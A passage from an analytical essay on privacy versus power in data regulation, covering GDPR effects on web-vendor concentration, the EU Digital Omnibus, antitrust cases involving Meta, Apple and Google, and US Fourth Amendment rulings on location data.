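The study measures concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly would score 10,000. Suppose websites have 100 links to four vendors, whose shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If every site drops the smallest vendor, 90 links remain, so vendor use falls by 10%. The other three then have shares of about 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, and the index rises to about 3,580, even though none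 of them gained a customer. If each vendor had instead lost a tenth of its links, use would also have fallen by 10%, but the index would have stayed at 3,000. A rising index therefore means that small vendors lost proportionately more.

Johnson and colleagues collected the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, for a total of more than 27,000 after removing overlaps. Their software opened each homepage as if the visitor were in France and recorded which vendors the site contacted. They did this just before the GDPR became enforceable and 13 more times by early December 2018.

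| Change since just before enforcement | One week later | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all types | −15% | roughly 0% |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | +0.6% |
| Advertising vendors per site | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

The average site cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4 in the first week. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one and then dropped one of them, 98.9% kept Google's. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, concentration would have fallen by 6%. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data but by only 6% among the rest.

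On the privacy-centred account, the first week was a success, because fewer companies received data about each visit. It was less clearly a success on the power-centred account. Google and Facebook had a larger share of a smaller market, but both lost websites. Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78% of the sites to 72%. Google's lead over other vendors grew, but its power over the people it tracked may have shrunk, because it could observe them on fewer sites.

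The websites themselves chose to keep the biggest vendors, perhaps because these offered a better service or seemed legally safer. The data here do not support the common explanation for such results, that people more readily consent to familiar companies. Concentration rose by about the same amount on sites with a consent tool as on sites without one, and popular sites rarely listed their vendors where visitors would notice.

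Johnson and colleagues are cautious about attributing these changes to the GDPR. They had no comparison group of websites that the law could not have affected, and only one scan from before enforcement. They measured links rather than prices or revenue. Most of the drop happened within two days of the deadline, which is hard to explain without the GDPR, but the recovery could have several causes. Vendor use was already growing, and regulators did not fine sites in this industry until December 2020. Only a third of the links that sites cut in the first week came back, so most of the recovery came from sites adding other existing vendors.

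Vendor use fell and concentration rose again when the advertising industry revised its consent system in 2020, and when France set a deadline for enforcing its cookie rules in 2021. This suggests that the changes in the first week were not due to chance. It is uncertain whether steady enforcement would have a lasting effect on competition.

Other studies agree more about the GDPR's benefits to privacy than about its costs to competition. *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026), which did have a control group, found that the GDPR removed about four trackers per publisher, or 14.79%. The law worked best against trackers that collect and share personal data and had little effect on advertising trackers, whereas Johnson and colleagues had found the sharpest early drop among advertising vendors. *Before and after GDPR* (2021)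 found no large change in how trackers were spread across apps in Britain's Google Play store, although that market was already highly concentrated.

*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviews 31 studies and finds modest gains in data protection alongside fewer start-ups, less innovation and more market concentration. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) also reports that smaller firms have lost ground, but suggests that closer scrutiny might push them to compete on privacy.

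Measured concentration also depends heavily on how researchers count. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) found concentration among web trackers to be six times as high after accounting for their prominence and grouping subsidiaries with their parent companies. Sites use many vendors at once, which keeps each vendor's share low, so Johnson and colleagues' starting index of 146 does not show that the market is highly competitive. The changes they found are therefore more informative than the levels.

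The studies show that a rule that reduces exposure can also leave a larger share of the remaining data with the strongest companies, but not that Europe had to choose between privacy and competition. Regulators could have pursued the largest vendors first, and competition authorities can now take GDPR breaches into account, as the Court of Justice confirmed in a case about Meta.

### The Digital Omnibus

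In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package also covers cookies, the AI Act and other digital laws, and the Commission presented it as a way to save €5 billion by 2029. The changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but the changes to data protection are still under negotiation.

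A European Commission proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes (*pseudonymisation*), keeps the key and sends the records to an AI company. Under the proposal, the records would not have counted as personal data for the company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients, even though the hospital could. The Court of Justice had already accepted in 2025 that coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, nevertheless warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

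The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, rejected the new definition. Its first draft also dropped proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The position the Council adopted on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition, but part of the Commission's idea returns in a new article, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus*. Under that article, coded data is not personal for an outside recipient who cannot identify anyone. How much data this exempts will depend on how good the recipient's software is at identifying people.

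The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to use personal data when developing and running AI. The Council, which represents national governments, rejected this in its April draft, and Agence Europe reported the decision under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Six months later the Council accepted the idea. People would keep a right to object. Companies could not deliberately gather sensitive data under the new exception, and would have to delete any they found or, if that was impossible, keep it out of the system's answers.

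The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026), a statement from noyb, the campaign group he founded. On noyb's reading, companies could use almost any personal data they hold, including old chats and data about people who were never their customers, as long as they did so "in the context of AI". Cornelißen disagrees, because a company relying on legitimate interests must already weigh them against the interests of the people concerned, and the new article leaves that test in place. If Cornelißen is right, the employer would still have to justify screening out job applicants who are carers, whereas on noyb's reading it could argue that using AI was justification enough.

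Even on Cornelißen's reading, the right to object would do little for many people. Someone who has never used a company's products may not know that it has her data, and an objection made after training may be too late to remove what the model has learned. Individual control tends to fail in these ways whatever the lawful ground for processing data.

#### The case for the change

Supporters argue that companies already rely on legitimate interests to train AI and need to know whether the law allows it. In 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts, but courts elsewhere might decide differently. Ireland's ministers, who led the Council's negotiations, also say the package will cut costs and make European businesses more competitive. Some supporters of reform think the package has become too cautious. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands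 the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council's June draft for moving many of the reforms into explanatory passages and regulators' guidance, which do not bind companies in the same way as the law's articles. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, likewise says the package has taken a step in the wrong direction.

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had wanted to exempt some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether and thought the Council's text protected trade secrets too weakly, so its vote was not for stricter privacy rules.

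Arguments about power appear on both sides. Although noyb speaks of a fundamental right to data protection, much of its complaint is about who would benefit. It argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft have collected far more data than European companies have, and have more money to exploit it. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* similarly argues that many of the Commission's provisions would work against its own aims. On the other side, Aura Salla, a conservative member of the European Parliament, says that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. She would rather European companies used it than American ones.

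The evidence on concentration does not settle this dispute. It suggests that strict rules on sharing data between companies can favour the largest vendors, so relaxing them might help smaller ones. But permission to train AI on data a company already holds is most useful for private data, such as old messages, and the largest platforms hold the most of it. Start-ups would also gain, because they could use the same permission to train on public web pages, but noyb is probably right that the biggest companies would gain more.

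The Council's safeguards for AI training mostly address the exposure of personal information. They could stop a chatbot from revealing someone's illness, but they would not affect who controls the chatbot or how widely other organisations depend on it. A power-centred reformer might allow the training only if large companies shared some of the benefits with competitors or the public, a condition the privacy-centred account gives no reason to demand.

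#### In Parliament

The Council's position is not yet law. Salla and Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, are jointly preparing the European Parliament's response. They have more than 1,500 amendments to consider and disagree sharply (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Kaljurand says she will not compromise on data protection, while Salla wants real deregulation. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the Council.

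Those negotiations partly concern how easily companies may refuse people access to their own data. The Commission would let them refuse people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, and the Council also wants to make it easier to turn down unfounded or excessive requests. An Uber driver who asks for data in order to contest a dismissal may have no secret to protect. On a narrow privacy-centred view, such a request looks like a misuse of the law, but a power-centred writer would want the law to allow it. According to Turki, a European Trade Union Institute study found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

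## Competition law and personal data

Data protection law applies to organisations of all sizes, while competition law mainly concerns large ones. Competition law is also more explicitly aimed at private power.

In the European Union, a company is *dominant* if it can act largely without regard to its competitors and customers. Dominance is lawful unless the company abuses it, for example by exploiting customers through unfair prices or terms, or by shutting out rivals by means other than offering a better product. American law is narrower. A company breaks the Sherman Act of 1890 if it uses improper means to win or keep a monopoly, but a lawful monopolist may charge whatever customers will pay.

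Many online services are free, so competition authorities often treat privacy as part of a service's quality. A company with few rivals might collect more data, much as another might raise its prices. To test for market power, economists usually ask whether a company could profitably raise its price by 5 or 10%. That test doesn't work when the price is zero, but they can instead ask whether the company could profitably offer less privacy.

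Suppose a free messaging app earns €20 a year from each user. It starts reading users' contact lists, which helps advertisers and raises its income to €22 per user. The change is profitable if fewer than one user in eleven leaves. If hardly anyone leaves, the company may have market power, or users may not have noticed the change. Treating privacy as part of a service's quality also implies that other improvements can make up for a loss of privacy. Someone concerned about exposure would find that odd, because any improvement in traffic from the city's cameras would not lessen the wrong done to the clerk's former partner.

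### Meta and the German competition authority

In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook from combining people's data without their voluntary consent. To use Facebook, people had to accept terms that let the company collect their data from other sources. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* (2023), these sources included Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites and apps, and the company linked the data to each person's Facebook account.

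The Bundeskartellamt calculated that Facebook had more than 95% of daily social network users in Germany. People who disliked Facebook's terms had no comparable network to switch to, so ticking a box to accept them was not a free choice. The authority concluded that Facebook was exploiting its users and relied on the GDPR to show that the terms were unfair.

Facebook, which later became Meta, objected that judging breaches of the GDPR was a job for data protection regulators. The Court of Justice ruled in July 2023, in case C-252/21, that a competition authority may find a GDPR breach if it needs that finding to establish an abuse, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Meta* (2023) explains. VBB's *Meta* (2023) adds that the authority must try to cooperate with data protection regulators.

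The court also held that people can freely consent to a dominant company's terms, but that dominance is an important reason to doubt that they did, and that the company has to prove the consent was valid. The company must not cut users off from the service altogether for refusing uses of their data that the service does not need. If necessary, it may charge them an appropriate fee for an equivalent version.

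The two accounts support each other in this case. Combining the records exposed people and gave Meta an advantage over rivals that had only their own data. A small social network with the same terms might also have broken the GDPR, but its users could have left, so it would not have abused a dominant position. Germany's Federal Court of Justice put more weight on users' lack of choice in 2020. It thought many users wanted to reveal less and that, in a competitive market, another network would probably have let them.

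The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024, after Meta had given users more control over how their data was combined and withdrawn its appeal. The case had lasted more than five years. It ended without a fine, and Meta still owned all three services. The case may have had more influence on legislation. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) calls it a direct inspiration for the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which generally bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across services without consent. Meta then offered Europeans a choice between a paid subscription and personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA because that choice did not include a free version that used less of their data.

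### Apple's privacy prompt

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) on iPhones and iPads in April 2021. Before an app can track someone across other companies' apps and websites for advertising, it has to ask permission through a prompt. If the person refuses, Apple withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the device. On the privacy-centred account, companies should build features like this.

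France's competition authority nevertheless fined Apple €150 million over ATT in March 2025. Loeve and Foo reported for Reuters that this was the first time a competition regulator had fined Apple over ATT. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million that December.

Neither authority objected to asking people for permission. According to Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, the problem was that agreeing to Apple's prompt did not count as valid consent under French law, so app publishers had to ask again in their own pop-up. Users therefore had to agree twice, although a single refusal was enough. Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent until it released iOS 15, and after that it asked only once.

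Suppose 100 people open a news app and 50 agree to Apple's prompt. The publisher has to ask again, and 10 of the 50 change their minds, so it can track 40. Apple asks the same 100 people only once about its own personalised advertising, so it might keep all 50. The French authority found that this hurt small publishers most, because they depend on data from other companies, whereas Meta and Google have plenty of their own.

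The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reasoned similarly. It described Apple as "super-dominant" in distributing apps to iPhone users, and held that Apple could have protected users equally well while letting developers obtain consent in a single step. According to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, the authority found that ATT let Apple collect more valuable data than outside developers could, which benefited Apple's advertising business.

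*Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) reports that Apple said it would appeal against the Italian decision and defended its "strong privacy protections". Apple has also said that ATT treats every developer alike, including Apple. That is true in a sense, but Apple defines "tracking" as linking data from different companies, so a company with many services of its own can learn a great deal without showing the prompt. Apple is also appealing in France, where a court had not yet ruled on the merits in April 2026, according to the online record *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

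Apple's best argument is that the complaint in France came from the advertising industry, which wants to track more people. A single prompt might well let the news app track 50 people instead of 40. But the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, advised that small changes to Apple's prompt could meet the legal requirements and still make refusing as easy as agreeing. The ten people who changed their minds may have understood the second question better, or they may have been tired of pop-ups, in which case the second prompt protected them only by accident.

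A power-centred critic would worry more that one company sets the privacy rules for every app on the iPhone. In October 2025, Apple warned that lobbying might force it to withdraw App Tracking Transparency (ATT) in Europe. A dispute between businesses would then deprive users of a protection they value, and users have no vote on whether Apple keeps it.

### Making Google share what it knows

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements shown alongside search results. Google had been paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) puts those payments at $26 billion a year.

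The defaults brought Google more searches, and Google used the data from them to improve its results, which attracted more users and left rivals further behind. Rivals also seem to improve when they have more data. Mehta found that on Windows desktops, where Microsoft's Edge browser uses Bing by default, the extra searches had helped bring Bing's quality nearly level with Google's.

The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Judge Mehta refused to order the sale or to ban payments for default placement, but Google must now limit these deals to one year and cannot make them exclusive. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), Google must also help "qualified competitors", in some ways that expose users much more than others.

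Google has to give competitors a list of the web pages in its index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. The list contains nothing about who searched for what. Google must also supply competitors with ready-made search results for five years. Competitors can use these results for up to 40% of their American searches in the first year and a falling share after that. Each competitor decides how much to tell Google about its users, except for what Google needs to run the service, detect abuse and obey the law.

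DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, feared that Google could refuse to supply it by arguing that strong privacy terms were not "ordinary". Mehta rejected most of the wording that would have allowed this.

The conflict between privacy and competition is sharpest over *user-side data*, the records of searches and clicks that Google uses to build some of its ranking models. Google must give these records to competitors at least twice. The federal and state governments that sued will decide how Google must alter the records before sharing them, with advice from a five-person technical committee. Competitors must meet security standards, accept audits and show every year that they still intend to compete. They may not sell or share the data without permission.

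Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's lawyers repeatedly raised concerns about users' privacy during the case. The concern was reasonable, even though Google had an obvious interest in keeping the data to itself. According to PPC Land's *Google ordered to share Glue data system in landmark antitrust ruling*, privacy experts on both sides thought anonymisation could protect users but would make the data somewhat less useful. Judge Mehta was less confident, writing in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that even after safeguards the records were "still likely to contain highly sensitive information".

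#### The appeal

Google has asked the federal appeals court in Washington to throw out the whole judgment. It argues that Mehta should have worked out how much ground rivals would have gained if Google had obeyed the law, and limited the remedy to that. The Justice Department replies that nobody can reconstruct how the market would have developed over more than ten years, and that a monopolist should bear the risk of that uncertainty. The department has also appealed to obtain the ban on default payments, but it no longer seeks the sale of Chrome.

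In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the sharing of data and search results during the appeal. The sharing was still months away, and nobody could yet say what harm it would do (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes the order). Google may ask again. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October Google complained that the government's plans for carrying out the order went beyond what Mehta had intended. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as 9 December.

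### Rare searches

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data with rivals. Google's first dataset left out between 90 and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, and no rivals made meaningful use of it. In July 2026 the Commission therefore specified in detail what Google must provide.

Rare searches are the hardest to deal with. A small search engine can learn from its own users what people want when they type "weather". It gets few searches about an unusual disease or an obscure machine part, so it has the most to gain from Google's records of those. But these rare searches are also among the most likely to identify someone.

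In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing their names with numbers. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia, because AOL had kept each person's searches together and hers mentioned her town and people with her surname. The Commission's rules prevent this by separating each search from the others in the data that rivals receive. Google must also remove searches that contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people who share a location, type of device and language.

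The groups would not be enough by themselves, because 1,000 people can have the same kind of phone while only one of them types a particular sentence. Separating the searches also makes them less useful. When someone types "jaguar" and then "jaguar car", the second search clarifies the first, but a rival will not know that the same person typed both.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
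| Who can get user data | Competitors that meet security standards and show each year that they plan to compete | Search engines, and chatbots with search, that pass yearly audits |
| Protection before sharing | Governments that sued decide, with expert advice | Separated searches, no rare terms, groups of at least 1,000 |
| Permitted uses | Search, search advertising and competing AI products | Improving search; no training of general-purpose AI models |
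| How often | At least twice | Continuously, for up to five years per recipient |
| Status | Under appeal | Google must finalise prices by January 2027 |

Before the decision, Coniglio (2026) argued in *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* that the Commission's proposals went well beyond what the DMA requires and would discourage innovation. The Commission answers that Google keeps its algorithms and shares only part of its data, in altered form.

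Sharing Google's data with rivals weakens its hold on search, but each new copy could leak. If each company holding the data had an independent 1% chance of a leak each year, adding five recipients would raise the annual chance of at least one leak from 1% to almost 6%. The comparison is rough, since the recipients' altered copies would reveal less than Google's own. Letting Google keep the data private would avoid the extra risk but leave rivals as far behind as before.

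Privacy International's *Which comes first, the Google search monopoly or the data?* points out that it would have been better if Google had never collected and kept so much data. That suggests a different remedy, requiring Google to delete data it gained through illegal deals. Deletion would reduce exposure and take away some of Google's advantage. But rivals' search results would be no better, Google's might get worse, and its models would probably retain much of what they had learned from the data.

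The index and the ready-made results come closer to satisfying both accounts, because they help rivals without giving them anyone's search history. But the ready-made results leave rivals dependent on Google, so Mehta limited how many they could use. A cautious court might order these forms of help first and add user data only if rivals still could not compete. Mehta thought rivals needed all three, and he may have been right, given that Google had held its monopoly for more than ten years.

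### AI models, clouds and chatbots

Mehta included AI chatbots in the remedy because chatbots that search the web do a similar job to search engines, and he did not want Google's dominance to carry over to them. OpenAI, for example, could qualify for Google's data. A privacy-centred critic has more reason to worry about OpenAI getting this data than about a small search engine getting it, because OpenAI already stores many people's private conversations. The Commission's ban on linking search data with other datasets addresses the risk of combining the two.

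Regulators have also begun to investigate AI markets. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's policy of barring other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy during the authority's own inquiry. If rival chatbots return, WhatsApp users will have more choice, and more companies will receive what those users type.

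A month earlier the Commission had begun examining whether the DMA should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and it aimed to finish within a year. In July 2025 a panel at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had recommended investigating the same two companies under a similar British law. In the United States, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in a January 2025 report that cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic might make it harder for the developers to switch providers and might limit rivals' access to computing power. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

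These inquiries look beyond chatbots because models that appear to compete may all run on the same company's cloud or chips. Marciniak (2026) makes this point in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* and calls the result "private governance", in which a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules. Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when people need a service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them. More competition would make the service easier to replace but, as with bail software, would not give people a way to challenge its decisions.

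### Power without a monopoly

A competition authority might see a healthy market if the company with the AI assistant had four rivals of the same size that each stored as much about their users. Pettit would say that being able to choose a master does not make someone free. Being able to leave does give the assistant's user some protection, because a company that mistreats its users may lose them. But if she moves her records to a rival and the first company keeps a copy, both companies can use them against her.

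Rivals may even compete by collecting more personal data. Advertisers will usually pay more to reach people a company knows more about, so a new social network has a reason to track its users at least as closely as Meta does.

Meta's case in the United States shows how a very large company can be lawful. The FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly. The FTC argued that Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning keeping up with friends and family, and that TikTok and YouTube were outside this market. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg rejected that argument. Friends' posts took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Much of the rest went on videos like those on TikTok, and people switched readily between the services.

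Boasberg may well have been right about the market. The Bundeskartellamt had found Meta dominant, but it was assessing the German market nearly seven years earlier and counted fewer companies as competitors. Neither finding measures how much Meta knows about its users or how far it can influence them. A teenager who moves from Instagram to TikTok shows that Meta has competition, but she also gives a second company a record of what she watches.

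The FTC has appealed, and in August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others urged the appeals court not to revive the case against Meta, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that by September American enforcers had failed in all three attempts to break up big technology companies, most recently when a judge in Virginia let Google keep its advertising technology business. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

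Political power is even harder for competition law to limit. The owner of a social network popular with politicians and journalists could promote a candidate even if the network had a tiny share of the advertising market. Competition law would not restrain the mayor with the anonymous crowd counts either, because sending in the police is not a business activity.

Antitrust reformers can reply that the law once had wider aims. Senator John Sherman, after whom the 1890 Act is named, compared monopolists to kings. Breaking up large companies would also leave each owner with less money and fewer users to draw on in politics. But enforcers must persuade judges with evidence about markets, as the FTC found. A law requiring platforms to open their feeds to outside auditors before an election would not need that evidence and could cover small networks as well as monopolies.

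## Police searches and bulk interception in the courts

Constitutions and human rights treaties might restrain the mayor who clears a square, which competition law cannot do. In the United States, the main limit on police surveillance is the Fourth Amendment, which bans "unreasonable searches and seizures". In Europe, it is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Judges usually apply both by asking about privacy, but they often explain why privacy matters by pointing to the power of the state.

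### From trespass to expectations of privacy

American courts used to judge police searches by whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld federal agents' warrantless taps on bootleggers' telephones because the agents had not trespassed.

The Court changed its approach in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded Charles Katz passing on betting information. They never entered the booth, but the Court held that they had carried out a search. In a separate opinion, Justice John Harlan proposed the test that courts still use. Under that test, officers conduct a search if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

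Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. They must show a judge or magistrate that they have *probable cause*, a good reason to think they will find evidence, and the warrant must describe what they may search. They usually need no reason for actions that don't count as searches. Under *Katz*, therefore, whether the Fourth Amendment applies depends on exposure, but the warrant it then requires is a check on power.

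The Court soon narrowed this protection. It held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips kept by their bank (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) or in the telephone numbers they dialled (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979). In both cases, the Court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given information to a business and taken the risk that the business would pass it on. This became the *third-party doctrine*, the rule that people generally lose constitutional protection for records they hand to a business. The doctrine treats privacy as secrecy, so the police may learn what a customer has already revealed to a bank. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, that conclusion would not follow, because the norms of banking do not include telling the police.

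*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first large exception. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered phone companies to reveal which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records logged his position about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that people cannot take part in modern life without a phone, so they do not really choose to share their movements. The records also cover everyone and go back in time, so police can retrace a suspect's movements from weeks before anyone suspected him. The Court did not decide whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant.

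### The geofence case

The Supreme Court of the United States answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. In May 2019 an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Camera footage seemed to show him talking on a mobile phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which makes a company identify the phones in a particular area at a particular time.

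Google could comply because its Location History service recorded the position of users' phones about every two minutes. The service could place a phone within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. More than 500 million people had switched the service on. The warrant set out three steps.

| Step | What Google gave the police | Users covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, without names | 19 |
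| 2 | Locations anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

Prosecutors charged Okello Chatrie, one of the three, with the robbery. Google had received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was not a search because the data revealed too little. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, disagreed. She reasoned that one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can reveal a great deal, and that an officer who opens a front door only a crack has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the Court found a search where agents had recorded 18 minutes of conversation.

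The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to use Location History. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the police might obtain the records. People opt in to something for almost everything they do on a smartphone, including sending email and storing photos, so accepting the government's argument could have removed protection from those too. The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location records from a company, however short the period.

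#### Power inside a privacy test

Several of Kagan's reasons are about power. She quotes earlier decisions on the Amendment's purposes, such as protecting people from "arbitrary invasions by governmental officials" and obstructing "a too permeating police surveillance". She uses the second purpose to explain why a two-hour limit is little comfort. Officials can choose those two hours from a record of everything, so the government has "a virtual panopticon". (The philosopher Jeremy Bentham's panopticon was a prison in which unseen guards could watch any inmate at any time.) Kagan also points out that police could use the records to see who attended a protest march or political rally.

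This argument depends much more on what officials could find out about anyone than on what they found out about Chatrie, so it is close to Pettit's idea of domination. However, a court considers the argument only if someone had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Nobody can reasonably expect a crowd in a public square to go uncounted, so the mayor's anonymous counts would probably not be a search, and no judge would ask whether the mayor's power was arbitrary. But a single look at one person's phone location is a search, even though it barely changes what the state can do.

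Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, was more concerned with who had made the decisions. The magistrate approved the warrant once, and it let officers choose whose movements to follow at the second step and whose names to demand at the third. Officers first asked for extra information on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted, so in Jackson's view the company's staff supplied the check that the magistrate should have provided. The supposedly anonymous data from the second step included trips to and from private homes, a school and a hospital, and a trail that ends at someone's home may be enough to identify them. Jackson would have held at least the last two steps unconstitutional.

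Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search but would abandon the *Katz* test, because he thinks judges have no sound way to decide which expectations of privacy are reasonable. He would ask whether the government had searched someone's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his Location History, so it belonged to him even though Google stored it, just as a car still belongs to a driver who hands the keys to a valet. This test is more definite than *Katz*, but it suits Location History better than the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*, which customers never see and cannot edit.

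Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have applied the third-party doctrine. He asked why phone locations deserve protection if bank records do not, since card payments can also reveal which clinics, churches and bars a person visits. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of his reasoning. She accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

#### What remains undecided

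The Court sent the case back to the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, because courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. Alito therefore called the ruling an advisory opinion.

Chatrie had also argued that Google had to look through the records of all its Location History users to find the 19, which was like opening every safe deposit box in a bank. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that this argument would also threaten "tower dumps", in which police get a list of every phone connected to a tower, and searches for everyone who typed a particular query into Google. It adds that the ruling leaves open whether the government can buy similar data from brokers.

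Google had already removed the largest source of data for such searches. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer comply with geofence warrants for that data. This change may protect more people than the ruling does, but, as with Apple's privacy prompt, users have no say in whether the company keeps it in place.

### What police see and what they do

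Stuntz (1995), in *Privacy's Problem and the Law of Criminal Procedure*, suggests an answer to Alito's question about bank records. He pointed out that the Fourth Amendment protected lunch bags and the undersides of stereos but not bank records, and he thought no sensible weighing of privacy against the needs of the police could explain the difference. He argued that modern government depends on information, and that judges who protected privacy consistently would have to question tax forms and workplace inspections. In his account, they therefore make exceptions wherever privacy would interfere with ordinary regulation.

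Stuntz's larger complaint was that the law regulates what police officers can see much more closely than what they can do to people. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer who suspected three men of planning a robbery grabbed one of them, spun him round and searched his clothes. Under the rules that followed, police need more justification to search a suspect's pockets than to stop him in the street, though an innocent man would probably mind being seized in public more.

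In another of Stuntz's examples, police looking for a robbery suspect entered his sister's home without a warrant. The family said one officer punched her husband in the face and another hit their ten-year-old daughter. But the courts that discussed the family's Fourth Amendment claim considered only whether the officers were entitled to enter.

Stuntz wanted judges to ask whether officers' reasons justified the force or intimidation they used. He admitted this would be difficult. Courts enforce the Fourth Amendment mainly by excluding evidence, which does not help someone the police beat when they were not looking for evidence. Limits on force would also have to be vague, perhaps forbidding only gross negligence.

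His argument applies well to some AI-assisted policing. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam's car after a plate reader matched its number to that of a stolen motorcycle from another state. Officers ordered Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, out of the car at gunpoint and handcuffed some of them. A number plate is on public display, so the camera had revealed almost nothing, and the software led officers to a false conclusion. The serious harm came from the officers' actions after the match. A department that receives more automated alerts will have more such encounters unless it makes officers check the alerts first.

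#### Two replies to Stuntz

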